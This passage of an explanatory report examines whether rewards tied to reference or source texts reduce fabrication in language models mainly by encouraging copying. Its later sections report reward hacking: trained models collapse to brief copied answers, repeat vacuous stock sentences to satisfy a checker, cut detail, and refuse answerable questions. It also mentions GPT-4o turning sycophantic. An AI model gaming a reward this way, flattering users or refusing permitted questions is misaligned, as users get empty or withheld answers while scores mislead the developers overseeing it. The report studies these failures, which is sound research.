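# Do rewards tied to a reference text cut fabrication only by encouraging copying?

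## References, rewards, fabrication and copying

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text whether or not anything supports it. Some of what they write is false, and some has no basis in the document a user asked them to summarize. Developers try to correct this partly through training. A scoring program compares the model's output with another text, usually called the "reference", and gives the output a numerical score, the reward. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

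Rewards tied to a reference text can lower the rate at which a model makes things up, but they may do so by encouraging it to copy. Repeating a document word for word is the surest way to avoid misreporting it, so a model that has learned only to repeat will do well on most tests of accuracy while giving its reader little that the document didn't already offer. *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) argues that unless researchers on automatic summarization report how much a system copies, nobody can tell whether it has become better at summarizing or has just started to quote more.

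### The reference answer and the source text

Researchers attach the word "reference" to objects that have little in common, and a good deal of confusion about copying starts there.

A *reference answer* is an answer or summary that a person or a strong language model wrote in advance. The training data pairs it with a question. The model in training receives only the question and writes its own answer, which a scoring program then compares with the reference. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used this method to train models to follow instructions. They selected 5,000 instructions from a pool of 50,000, in which people had written 45 percent of the reference answers and chatbots the rest.

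A *source text* is the document on which an answer should rest. For a summary, it is the article. For a chatbot that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), it is the passages that a search turned up, which the system pastes into the prompt. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) studies a *faithfulness reward* for RAG answers. A separate model, the checker, estimates the probability that the passages support each sentence of the answer. The reward is the share of sentences that clear a threshold, calculated without a reference answer. If four sentences out of five pass, the answer earns 0.8.

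The model can copy from the source text because it is in the prompt while the model writes, but the reference answer is never in the prompt. Training can still move a model toward typical features of reference answers, such as their length, their layout, and facts the model had already half learned. Chang and colleagues also went through their 5,000 instructions only once, so the model had little chance to memorize the answers.

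The separation can fail in one case, summarization, where datasets contain an article for the prompt and a reference summary for the scorer. If the person who wrote the summary took its sentences from the article, a model that copies the article will resemble the summary too, so rewarding that resemblance indirectly rewards copying. *Newsroom* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018) found that the reference summaries in the CNN and Daily Mail dataset, a standard training set in the field, strongly tend to borrow wording from the articles.

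Papers on reinforcement learning use "reference model", or just "the reference", in a third sense, to mean the model as it stood before this stage of training. Pham and colleagues use the word both for that model and, in the same paper, for reference answers. *Starting model* is the clearer name, because the model is a set of weights and nobody checks an output against it word by word for truth.

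### One passage and three summaries

Take this passage as the source text:

> The Golden Gate Bridge opened to traffic in May 1937. Building it had taken four years and cost eleven men their lives.

And take three summaries of it, each ten words long:

- Copied: "The Golden Gate Bridge opened to traffic in May 1937."
- Reworded: "Eleven people died before the Golden Gate Bridge could open."
- Enriched: "Eleven people died before San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge opened."

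All three summaries are true, so they are equal in *factuality*, which is agreement with the world. They differ in *faithfulness*, which is agreement with the source text, whether or not that text is true. The copied summary is faithful because it repeats the passage. The reworded one is also faithful, because a reader can infer its claim from the passage's two sentences together, though neither states it alone. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) explicitly exempt paraphrase and inference from what they count as errors. The enriched summary is unfaithful because it mentions San Francisco, which appears nowhere in the passage and must have come from somewhere else.

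A summary can also be faithful to its source but false, for example if it repeats a misprint of 1937 as 1973.

*Hallucination* is the usual term for either sort of failure, and "fabrication" is the loose everyday word for both. Researchers use the more specific terms inconsistently. A recent survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), divides hallucinations into a factuality type, which conflicts with knowledge of the world, and a faithfulness type, which strays from the input. Maynez and colleagues, however, use "factual hallucination" for a statement that is missing from the document but true, such as the one about San Francisco, whereas the survey's "factuality" hallucinations are false. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) documents several overlapping schemes and treats the lack of a common one as an obstacle to measuring the problem.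 When a study reports a drop in hallucination, it is therefore worth checking whether the researchers counted unsupported statements or untrue ones.

Researchers disagree about whether a summary may add true facts that its source lacks. Maynez and colleagues discuss a BBC article on Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had just picked to run for mayor of London. The journalist's own summary gave the year of the election, 2016, which the article did not, and one of the models they tested also added the correct year. They accept such additions if they are true, arguing that background knowledge can improve a summary just as a writer's knowledge of the game improves a sports report. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, have in mind medical questions, where the reader often cannot tell a sound addition from an unsound one, and they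 want the answer to stay with the text provided. A faithfulness reward builds in this stricter position and gives no credit for additions, even true ones.

A summary can also be unfaithful by wrongly combining elements that are all in the article, as when another system in the same study described Goldsmith's rival Sadiq Khan as a former mayor of London. Maynez and colleagues call this kind of error *intrinsic*, and an addition from outside the article *extrinsic*.

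### Counting shared words

A summary is *extractive* to the extent that its wording comes from the source text, and *abstractive* to the extent that it describes the contents in new language. Most real summaries are somewhere in between, so Grusky and colleagues devised two numbers for the degree of borrowing. A program goes through the summary from left to right. At each word it looks for the longest run of words that also occurs in the article, marks that run as a copied fragment, and carries on after it. If there is no match, the word counts as new. Then:

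- coverage = (sum of the fragment lengths) ÷ (number of words in the summary)
- density = (sum of the squared fragment lengths) ÷ (number of words in the summary)

Coverage is the proportion of words that are borrowed. Density is the average, over all words, of the length of the fragment each word belongs to, counting zero for a new word. Squaring the fragment lengths gives this average because a four-word fragment contributes four for each of its four words. The reworded summary has ten words and two fragments, "Eleven" (one word) and "the Golden Gate Bridge" (four words). Its coverage is (1 + 4) ÷ 10, or 0.5, and its density is (1² + 4²) ÷ 10, or 1.7. The copied summary is a single ten-word fragment, so its coverage is 1 and its density is 10. Long and colleagues apply the same formulas to chatbot answers.

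Comparison with a reference answer works by similar counting, against a different text. ROUGE, the customary measure in summarization, comes in several versions, and the simplest, ROUGE-1, counts single words in common. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, also counts runs of two, three and four words. Suppose the reference answer for the bridge is "Eleven workers died while building San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", again ten words. The enriched summary shares seven of them, so its ROUGE-1 score is 0.7. (With texts of unequal length, it matters whether one divides by the length of the output or of the reference answer, and researchers often report a blend of the two.)

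| Summary | Faithful | Factual | ROUGE-1 with the reference answer | Coverage of the passage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | yes | yes | 0.3 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Reworded | yes | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Enriched | no | yes | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

An *overlap reward*, which rises with the number of words an output shares with a reference answer, would rank the enriched summary first and the copied one last. A faithfulness reward would give the copied and reworded summaries the maximum score and the enriched one zero. Because these incentives differ, evidence about one does not carry over to the other. The overlap ranking also depends on who wrote the reference answer. If that person had used the first sentence of the passage, the copied summary would have scored a perfect 1.

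The enriched summary has a BLEU score of 0.43. BLEU takes the shares of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that match the reference answer (here 7/10, 4/9, 3/8 and 2/7), multiplies them and takes the fourth root. It also lowers the score of an output shorter than the reference answer, multiplying it by about 0.37 if the output is half as long. The copied and reworded summaries share no run of four words with the reference answer, so their scores are zero. Chang and colleagues smooth the counts so that a lack of matches at one length doesn't make the whole score zero.

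None of these numbers measures truth. Coverage and density are identical for the reworded and the enriched summary, though only one of them is faithful. Grusky and colleagues warn that even high coverage doesn't guarantee truth, because a writer can rearrange borrowed words into a new claim. "Four men opened the Golden Gate Bridge in 1937" takes every word from the passage, for a coverage of 1, but the passage doesn't support it. Its density is only 2.3, which reveals the rearrangement. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, one system's summary scored 45.7 out of 100 on ROUGE even though it got Goldsmith's first name and party wrong and described him as already elected mayor.

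### From a score to a changed model

Reinforcement learning uses such scores to change the model. Much of the recent work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, 64 in DeepSeek's training on mathematics and eight in the experiments of Pham and colleagues. GRPO scores each answer, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the answer's *advantage*, determines how strongly the next update raises or lowers the probability of every word in that answer. An older method needed a second model of about the same size to predict the score, but GRPO uses the group's average instead.

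If the three bridge summaries form one group, their average ROUGE-1 reward is 0.5, and the advantages are −1.2 for the copied summary, 0 for the reworded one and +1.2 for the enriched one. A faithfulness reward scores them 1, 1 and 0, which gives advantages of +0.7, +0.7 and −1.4. This reward reinforces the copied and reworded summaries equally, so copying will become more common only if, over many prompts, copied sentences pass the checker more often than sentences the model composes itself.

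Most recipes have also included a *KL penalty*, which discourages the model from moving away from the starting model's output probabilities. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each word the model produces, the training program compares the probability the model now assigns to it with the probability the starting model would have assigned. If a word has gone from 0.2 to 0.8, the logarithm of the ratio is about 1.4. The program averages these terms, multiplies the result by a small weight (0.04 in DeepSeek's case) and sets it against the reward. The penalty is largest where the new model gives a high probability to something the starting model gave a low one. It applies to any departure from the starting model, so it penalizes learning to paraphrase more carefully as well as drifting into copying.

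Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the KL penalty as the most popular safeguard against training too hard on one reward. In *Lecture 10* of the accompanying 2026 course, however, Lambert says that many developers of reasoning models dropped the penalty, and that the makers of the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 train agents without it. Lambert's own team left it out of a training recipe for command-line agents after finding that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

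The safeguard exists because of *reward hacking*, raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A reward is always a stand-in for something harder to measure, and an optimizer will exploit any gap between the two. Lambert gives the example of GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that turned sycophantic in the spring of 2025 after one training signal overpowered the main rewards. The new version did well on standard benchmarks, and users in trials preferred it. Expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage.

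In theory, a faithfulness reward leaves obvious shortcuts because it measures only the share of sentences that are faithful to the passages. A safe one-sentence answer earns as much as a full and careful one, and a sentence copied from the passages earns as much as one that combines them. Pham and colleagues therefore classify copying as reward hacking. Long and colleagues would not, because they want to encourage copying. The two groups could agree on every measurement and still disagree about this, because whether a shortcut counts as a hack depends on the purpose of the reward.

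### The question, and four answers to it

Rewards tied to a reference text involve a trade-off if they reduce fabrication by increasing copying, and if this serves the reader worse. Each condition needs separate evidence.

More copying can lower a model's error rate without making its own sentences more reliable. If a model gets one in five of its own sentences wrong and one in twenty of those it copies, training that raises the copied share of its answers from half to nine tenths lowers the overall error rate from 12.5 to 6.5 percent, even if its own sentences are as unreliable as before. Testing whether a reward does more than this requires a control that copies equally much. Ladhak and colleagues built one by sorting training summaries by coverage and training the same summarizer on each group, with no step aimed at accuracy. This showed how much faithfulness to expect at each level of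 copying, and they call any faithfulness beyond that *effective faithfulness*. If the reward raises effective faithfulness, copying cannot be the whole explanation.

Rewards based on reference answers need a different test, because the prompt often contains no source text for the model to copy. In those cases, one can test whether the model has become more factual or has only adopted the style of the reference answers.

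A reader may want two passages connected, a long document summarized, or an answer to a question that the source text covers only in part. An answer made of quotations can fail at all of these. But it can be exactly right when the reader needs the precise wording of a dosage or a contract clause, and then fabrication falls and copying rises with no loss to the reader.

There are four competing views on whether these rewards reduce fabrication only by encouraging copying. One is that a model that scores as more faithful has mostly learned to copy more of its source. Defenders of copying reply that where errors are dangerous, an answer in the source's own words is better, so the reader loses nothing of value. Others would score the model against a good reference answer instead, arguing that it cannot copy text that was never in its prompt. The fourth view is that crude scoring is the problem,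 and that rewarding only supported sentences in the model's own words would remove the trade-off between fabrication and copying.

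## The case from summarization that greater accuracy comes from copying

In 2020 and 2021, researchers who trained neural networks to summarize news developed the view that models become more faithful mostly by copying more. They reasoned that rewording a phrase can introduce an error, so anything that makes a summarizer copy more should make it more faithful, whether or not its designers intended that.

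Most of the evidence comes from models that were far smaller than today's and learned by imitating reference summaries rather than from a reward. It is indirectly relevant to rewards because it shows how much copying can improve faithfulness.

### Errors and new wording

Durmus, He and Diab (2020) documented the pattern with human judgements in *FEQA*. They tested five summarizers on CNN/Daily Mail, whose reference summaries borrow wording from the articles, and on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with single-sentence reference summaries made almost entirely of new phrases. They discarded every output sentence that simply repeated a source sentence or part of one, because such sentences are very likely to be faithful. Crowdworkers then judged 200 of the remaining sentences for each summarizer on each dataset.

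Two of the summarizers were tested on both datasets, and both were much less faithful on XSum. A pointer-generator network, an older design with a built-in mechanism for copying words, scored 70 percent for faithfulness after training on CNN/Daily Mail and 40 percent after training on XSum. The share of its three-word sequences absent from the article rose from 13 to 97 percent. The faithfulness score of BERTSUM, which builds on the pretrained language model BERT, fell from 95 to 61 percent.

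One of the errors shows how rewording can combine facts incorrectly. An article reported that the world's oldest person, who was born on March 5, 1898, had died a few weeks after turning 117. A summarizer wrote that she had died on March 5, 1898, which was her birth date.

But the same figures include a counter-example. On CNN/Daily Mail, 39 percent of BERTSUM's three-word sequences were new, three times the pointer-generator's share, yet BERTSUM scored 95 percent for faithfulness and the pointer-generator scored 70 percent. A stronger model could copy less and still make fewer mistakes. The comparison between datasets also has a weakness, because XSum's reference summaries often contain facts that the articles lack, and a model that imitates them learns to add facts as well as to reword.

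### A control that copies equally much

Ladhak and colleagues used Gigaword and WikiHow for their control, which shows how much faithfulness to expect at each level of copying. Gigaword has about four million news items, and the model writes a headline from the article's first sentence. WikiHow has paragraphs of instructions with one-sentence summaries. The team avoided CNN/Daily Mail because its summaries copy too much, and XSum because too many of its summaries are unsupported.

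They divided each dataset's training examples into quartiles by coverage and fine-tuned a separate copy of BART, a 406-million-parameter model, on each quartile. A fifth copy, the baseline, was fine-tuned on all the examples. Every model summarized a random sample of 200 articles, and three crowdworkers judged whether the article supported each summary. A model's faithfulness score is the percentage of judgements that were "faithful".

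On Gigaword, the four control models scored as follows:

| Control model | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Least extractive quartile | 50.25 | 71.83 |
| Second quartile | 60.57 | 79.50 |
| Third quartile | 73.64 | 86.67 |
| Most extractive quartile | 86.94 | 89.17 |

Joining these points with straight lines gives the trade-off curve, which is steep at first and then flattens. Each extra point of coverage comes with about 0.74 points of faithfulness between the first two models, but only 0.19 between the last two. More copying therefore helps a model that borrows half its words much more than one that already borrows three quarters.

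The curve allows a fair test of methods designed to make summaries more faithful. One of them, Loss Truncation (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020), removes the training examples that the model predicts worst. With it, BART reached a coverage of 79.55 and a faithfulness of 87.17. That coverage lies 44 percent of the way from the third control model to the fourth, so by linear interpolation a control that copied as much would have a faithfulness of about 87.78. Loss Truncation scored 0.6 points lower.

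The same calculation works for the other systems:

| System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Curve at that coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.12 | 83.33 | 87.14 | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.55 | 87.17 | 87.78 | −0.6 |
| Training only on words a checker accepts | 78.23 | 86.33 | 87.53 | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.58 | 84.17 | 81.70 | +2.5 |
| Selector, stricter setting | 68.38 | 86.00 | 83.78 | +2.2 |

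(One of the paper's tables seems to have the WikiHow columns for coverage and faithfulness swapped, so the Gigaword figures are the safer ones to calculate with.)

Both established methods copied more than the baseline and scored higher on faithfulness, but neither rose above the curve on Gigaword. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from more extractive output. Their own numbers don't support that, because the baseline is so far below the curve. Loss Truncation raised coverage by 3.43 points, which on this stretch of the curve corresponds to about 0.6 points of faithfulness. The actual gain was 3.8 points, so copying would account for about a sixth of it. The rest brought the model from well below the curve to just beneath it.

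The third control model supports the same conclusion without any interpolation. It copied less than the baseline (73.64 against 76.12) but was more faithful (86.67 against 83.33). The most likely reason is its training data. The low-coverage quartiles probably include many headlines with material that is missing from the article, so a model trained without those headlines has fewer examples from which to learn to fabricate. Loss Truncation may work in much the same way.

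The remaining criticism is still damaging to the methods. Training on one quarter of the data, with no special effort at accuracy, would have matched Loss Truncation to within half a point. A defender of the copying view could also object that the baseline might have gained more from extra copying than the controls did, so the control curve's slope may not apply to it. Nobody measured that. With a sample of 200 articles, each score is uncertain by roughly two points either way, so Loss Truncation is effectively on the curve.

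### Choosing among several summaries

The selector in the table is the researchers' attempt to beat the curve without changing how any model writes. All four control models summarize the article. A checker, fine-tuned on the human judgements already collected, scores the four summaries, and the selector takes the most abstractive one that clears a threshold. With the stricter setting, it copied about eight points less than the baseline and scored almost three points higher. It also finished above the curve on WikiHow, which makes its lead on Gigaword less likely to be luck.

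When crowdworkers' judgements replaced the checker in selecting summaries, faithfulness reached 98 percent at a coverage of only 63.55, which suggests how much room there was for faithfulness without heavy copying. The 98 percent is inflated because the same judgements were used to both choose and score the summaries. Even so, for nearly every article, at least one of four modest models had written a headline that most judges accepted, and it was usually not the most heavily copied one.

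These systems were therefore limited by the difficulty of telling an accurate paraphrase from an inaccurate one, not by new wording itself. Reinforcement learning needs a scorer that can make the same distinction.

### Making one model copy more or less

Models that learned from different data may differ in more than how much they copy. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, got around this by taking a single trained model and altering its habits at the moment of writing. Their method multiplies the probability of a summary by a penalty for each fragment it copies:

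penalty = 2^(−L² ÷ h²)

Here L is the length of the fragment in words and h is a setting the researchers choose. If h is 4, copying four words in a row halves the summary's probability, and copying eight in a row cuts it to a sixteenth. The model will still copy a long phrase if the alternatives are poor enough. Using the reciprocal of the formula turns the penalty into a bonus for copying.

They ran four BART models under 17 settings in all and had people judge one randomly chosen sentence from each of 600 summaries per setting, 10,200 in total. They call the result "factuality" but define it as agreement with the article, which this report calls faithfulness. Their abstractiveness score runs from 0 for pure copying to 100 for text that shares nothing with its source.

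The model trained on CNN/Daily Mail behaved as the copying view predicts:

| Setting | Abstractiveness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for copying | 9.7 | 94.8 |
| No adjustment | 17.6 | 91.2 |
| Mild penalty (h = 4) | 43.5 | 87.0 |
| Strong penalty (h = 2) | 70.8 | 76.7 |

This is the best evidence that rewording itself causes errors, since the model and the articles stayed the same. But the penalty may cause some of the errors by forcing the model away from words it would otherwise have used, and a model that had learned to paraphrase might make fewer.

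Much of the copying, though, had added little to accuracy. The mild penalty cut the density of the summaries from 15.4 to 4.6 but lowered faithfulness by only four points. ROUGE scores hardly changed, and in a separate comparison of informativeness and coherence, people preferred the reworded summaries.

Copying also explains little of the difference in faithfulness between models. Dreyer and colleagues fitted a trend line to each model's results and used it to estimate faithfulness at an abstractiveness of 50. The estimates were 84.4 percent for the CNN/Daily Mail model and 56.7 percent for the XSum model, a gap of almost 28 points at the same level of copying, though the XSum figure lies slightly outside the range they tested. Even the strongest bonus for copying raised the XSum model's faithfulness only from 45.3 to 53.7 percent.

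Results from another pair of models suggest that training data causes the hallucination. Both models were trained to summarize groups of news stories using the same reference summaries, but one was given up to 800 words of each group and the other only 500. The second model therefore learned to hallucinate, because it more often had to imitate statements whose basis had been cut from its input. At an abstractiveness of 50, it scored 64.4 percent, against 68.9 percent for the first.

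### What newer models do

Encouraging a model to copy from its source still improves faithfulness in models from 2024. In *BLooP*, Iyer and Caragea (2026) raised the score of any word that would complete a two-word sequence found in the document. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they added 3 to the score, which multiplies the odds of such a word by about 20 relative to the others. Human judges found the summaries significantly more faithful and just as readable. The method involves no training, which makes it a simple baseline for any faithfulness reward to beat.

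The evidence on larger commercial models is weaker. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, had GPT-4.1 summarize 800 documents from eight datasets using a plain prompt and eight more elaborate ones, and ran the reasoning models o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same documents. Systems that reworded more tended to score lower on SummaC, an automatic measure of faithfulness. GPT-5 reworded the least of the twelve systems and scored highest, while GPT-4.1 reworded the most and scored lowest when prompted to plan before writing. The relationship is loose, however, because o3 reworded considerably more than GPT-4.1 did under a prompt to refine its drafts, and still scored higher.

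The human ratings show no such trend. Two doctoral students rated five of the systems for faithfulness on three of the datasets, using a scale from one to five. The most abstractive system had GPT-4.1 summarize a document piece by piece and then combine the results. It received 4.22, the same as the plain prompt. The lowest rating, 3.98, went to a procedure in which GPT-4.1 first extracted the important sentences and then wrote from those. GPT-5 received the highest rating, 4.42, but its summaries were also the most complete, so its lead may not come from staying close to the text.

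The disagreement between SummaC and the raters deserves some weight. Ladhak and colleagues had already found that three other automatic checkers gave higher scores to models that copied more. Durmus and colleagues had found that existing measures agreed less well with people on highly abstractive summaries. If a checker scores correct paraphrases too low, the trade-off it shows is partly its own error. A reward built on that checker would train the model to avoid even correct paraphrases.

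Newer models copy more than people do. *Not too long do read* (2025) compared very short summaries of scientific papers written by researchers with those written by several language models. The researchers used more phrases that were absent from the abstract than any model did, including Llama 4 and gpt-oss, the most abstractive of the models. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025) found a tension between using supplied knowledge accurately and wording it naturally and varyingly, which was stronger in smaller models. The numbers from BART therefore may not apply directly to a model hundreds of times larger.

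### Adding a reward

None of the evidence so far comes from training a model on a reward. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (Pasunuru and Bansal, 2018), an early experiment with rewards based on a reference summary, found no increase in copying. Pasunuru and Bansal trained a pointer-generator on CNN/Daily Mail. One version of their reward was the ROUGE score. Another used an entailment classifier, which estimates whether one text follows logically from another, to test whether each sentence of the output followed from the reference summary.

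Without a reward, 8.8 percent of the model's four-word sequences did not appear in the article. Either reward raised that to about 10.2 percent, a statistically significant but tiny change. With or without a reward, the model took about nine tenths of these sequences from the article. That left little room for more copying, so this is a weak test of whether a reward encourages it.

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, provide a better one. They used XSum, where models write mostly in new phrases and could easily have shifted toward copying. They started from an 11-billion-parameter T5 model already trained to imitate XSum's reference summaries. An entailment classifier estimated the probability that the finished summary followed from the article, and the reward was the logarithm of that probability.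 A KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point. The reward used no reference summary, so it is a faithfulness reward, applied to the whole summary at once.

The table compares the starting model with the version trained with the weaker KL penalty. The human figures come from 100 articles, with three raters per summary, and have a margin of error of about five points.

| Measure | Starting model | After training with the reward |
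|---|---|---|
| Summaries the classifier accepts | 63.9% | 94.7% |
| Coverage | 68.9 | 75.0 |
| Length in words | 21.7 | 17.7 |
| ROUGE-1 with the reference summary | 45.3 | 41.8 |
| Raters: supported by the article | 27.3% | 56.6% |
| Raters: covers the important points | 61.6% | 78.0% |
| Raters: concise | 35.0% | 61.0% |

The rise in coverage fits the copying view, but the trained model didn't copy more words than before. Multiplying coverage by length gives a rough count of borrowed words. By that count, the average summary went from about 15 borrowed words and 7 new ones to about 13 borrowed and 4 new. The model wrote fewer words of both sorts but cut a larger share of the new ones, as one would expect if many of those had been inventions. The borrowed runs remained very short. Roit and colleagues also take the higher coverage as a sign of fewer hallucinations.

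Six points of coverage also couldn't plausibly produce a gain of 29 points with human raters. Even on the steepest part of the Gigaword curve, six points of coverage correspond to less than five points of faithfulness. Dreyer and colleagues pushed their model much harder toward copying than this and gained only eight points on XSum. These comparisons cross models, datasets and raters, and Roit and colleagues built no control that copied as much, so we can't tell exactly how much of the gain came from copying. But the gap is wide enough that copying is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

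A more serious rival explanation is that the summaries came to say less. To see what the reward had changed, the researchers followed 200 summaries through training with the stronger KL penalty and examined 60 in which the classifier's label had changed, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, such as a place, a time or the reason for an arrest. In 13, it had made a detail less specific, for example by changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about two astronauts. A summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong, and coverage does not detect either change.

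Raters found the large model's shorter summaries more concise and better at covering what mattered, which suggests that the model mostly left out unsupported or minor details. But when the researchers gave a smaller model, a T5 with 220 million parameters, the same training, it learned to write summaries half as long as the reference summaries, which they describe as hacking the reward.

The reward also could not teach the model to avoid errors that the classifier missed. The classifier accepted 95 percent of the final summaries, but the raters found only 57 percent fully supported. Of 39 summaries that most raters rejected, 28 contained a small addition such as a name, a number or a job title, and the classifier had accepted most of these.

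XSum may also have made copying easier to avoid. Its summaries are one sentence long, and the starting model had already learned to condense a whole article into new words, which the KL penalty helped preserve. A chatbot that answers at length from retrieved passages can repeat whole sentences from them, and Pham and colleagues found that such copied sentences are so rarely unsupported that a faithfulness reward encourages copying.

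## How a reward for supported sentences teaches a model to copy

Before training any models, Pham and colleagues measured how much more readily a checker accepts copied sentences than sentences a model writes itself. They gave retrieved passages to two Qwen and two Llama models, each with three to nine billion parameters, and sampled eight answers to each question in four datasets. The prompt told the models to answer in their own words. They counted a sentence as *copied* if at least half of its words were in runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages, and as *authored* otherwise.

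The checker rejected authored sentences 1.8 to 8.1 times as often as copied ones, depending on the model and the dataset. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, it rejected 15.3 percent of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself and 4.2 percent of those it copied. (A copied sentence can still be wrong, since up to half of it may be new.)

Human labels suggest that the gap is real rather than an artifact of checkers of this kind, which tend to accept any sentence that shares many words with its source. RAGTruth, another of the datasets, includes answers from older models in which people marked the unsupported parts. Among 131,087 sentences, they found errors in 12.2 percent of the authored ones and 1.9 percent of the copied ones. The error rate fell steadily as copying increased, from 13.7 percent in the tenth of sentences with the least copying to 0.6 percent in the tenth with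 the most.

The five-word rule doesn't create the pattern either. Among sentences that two of the models wrote, the checker accepted 91 percent of the third that most resembled a passage sentence and 75 percent of the third that least resembled one.

### What a copied sentence adds to the reward

Suppose an answer has n sentences, n_c of them copied and n_a authored. Let s_c be the share of the copied sentences that the checker supports, and s_a the same share for the authored ones. The reward R is the number of supported sentences divided by the number of sentences:

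R = (n_c s_c + n_a s_a) ÷ n

If ρ stands for n_c ÷ n, the share of sentences that are copied, this becomes

R = ρ s_c + (1 − ρ) s_a = s_a + ρ (s_c − s_a)

So the reward rises linearly with the share of copied sentences, and the slope is the difference between the support rates of copied and authored sentences. In RAGTruth's human labels, the support rate is 0.878 for authored sentences (s_a) and 0.981 for copied ones (s_c), which gives a slope of 0.103. An answer of ten sentences, three of them copied, gets a reward of 0.878 + 0.3 × 0.103, or about 0.91. If the model replaces five more of its own sentences with copied ones, the reward rises to about 0.96. The share of unsupported sentences falls by more than half, from 9.1 to 4.0 percent, even though the support rate for the model's own sentences is still 0.878.

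A model that kept copying three sentences in ten would have to cut the error rate of its own sentences from 12.2 to 4.8 percent to earn the same 0.96. That is much harder to learn than repeating text already in the prompt.

The equation also shows a third route, because ρ rises when a model deletes the sentences it worded itself and keeps the copied ones. It does not predict which route training will take.

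The incentive to copy is present from the first update. Among the eight answers to each question, those that copied more tended to get higher rewards, for every model and dataset. Picking the highest-scoring of the eight increased copying even without training.

### Training on the reward

Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B for one pass over 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. The table gives the results on ASQA's evaluation questions. "Copy share" is the percentage of an answer's words that lie in copied runs. A sentence is *vacuous* if the checker accepts it based on the question alone, and the table gives vacuous sentences as a percentage of the model's supported authored sentences. "Exact match" is the percentage of ASQA's expected short answers that appear in the model's answer.

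| Training | Reward | Exact match | Words | Copy share | Refusals | Vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 |
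| DPO, equal copying in each pair | 90.4 | 43.8 | 59.7 | 44.9 | 6.1 | 21.5 |

With plain GRPO, the reward came close to its maximum while the answers became much less useful. By the end, 81 percent of them contained no authored sentence. Pham and colleagues describe this as a model that learned to copy, but the change in length matters at least as much. Multiplying copy share by length gives roughly 28 borrowed words and 45 new ones in an average answer before training, and 10 borrowed and 4 new ones afterwards. The trained model therefore copied fewer words than the starting model, even though copied words made up most of its answers. The answers shortened within the first quarter of training, whereas the copy share passed 70 percent only around the middle.

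The equation gives another reason to doubt that copying explains the whole improvement. The checker accepted 95.8 percent of the copied sentences in the starting model's sampled answers. If the trained model only copied, and its copied sentences were accepted at the same rate, it would score about 95.8 percent, but it scored 98.9. Presumably it also became more selective about which sentences to include, which is easier when an answer needs only one.

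With Llama-3.1-8B, the same training instead reduced the copy share from 45.5 to 4.6 percent. The model came to repeat a few stock sentences, most often "A film was made." and "A song was released.", which the checker accepted because the passages did mention a film or a song. The reward reached 99.8, while exact match dropped from 35.2 to 0.5. Although Llama copied more than Qwen before training, stock sentences were an easier way to earn the reward than copying. The reward favors any sentence the checker is unlikely to reject, whether or not it is a quotation.

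All these results come from one research group and from models of at most nine billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Each row of the table is a single training run, and the two runs with plain GRPO ended very differently, so the shortcut a model took in one run is weak evidence of what it would do in another. Repeating the runs would take little compute, since one on a nine-billion-parameter model took about three and a half hours on six GPUs.

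The test for copying is also crude, especially for very short answers. In one published example, a model trained with the KL penalty answered a question about *Game of Thrones* with "Game of Thrones is a fantasy series." That counts as copied because its first five words also occur in a passage about a board game. Some of the rise in copy share may therefore come from names and stock openings, which make up a larger part of a 14-word answer than of a 74-word one. The test also counts a close paraphrase as the model's own if it shares no run of five words with its source.

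### Penalties that led to other shortcuts

The usual safeguard against this outcome is the KL penalty. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) combines it with an all-or-nothing reward for error-free answers, so that the starting model's correct answers stay probable.

With the penalty at DeepSeek's default weight of 0.04, Qwen3.5-9B copied no more than before. But its answers were 18 percent shorter and more often vacuous, and it declined more than twice as many questions. Across five datasets, three of which Pham and colleagues used only for testing, it declined an average of 23 percent of questions, up from 5 percent. The smaller Qwen model declined 44 percent. One question it declined was about the tax on lottery winnings in California, although the passage stated that the state doesn't tax winnings from its own lottery.

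There is a theoretical reason why the penalty cannot remove the incentive. If training ran to its optimum, the probability of each answer y would be proportional to

(starting model's probability of y) × exp(R(y) ÷ β)

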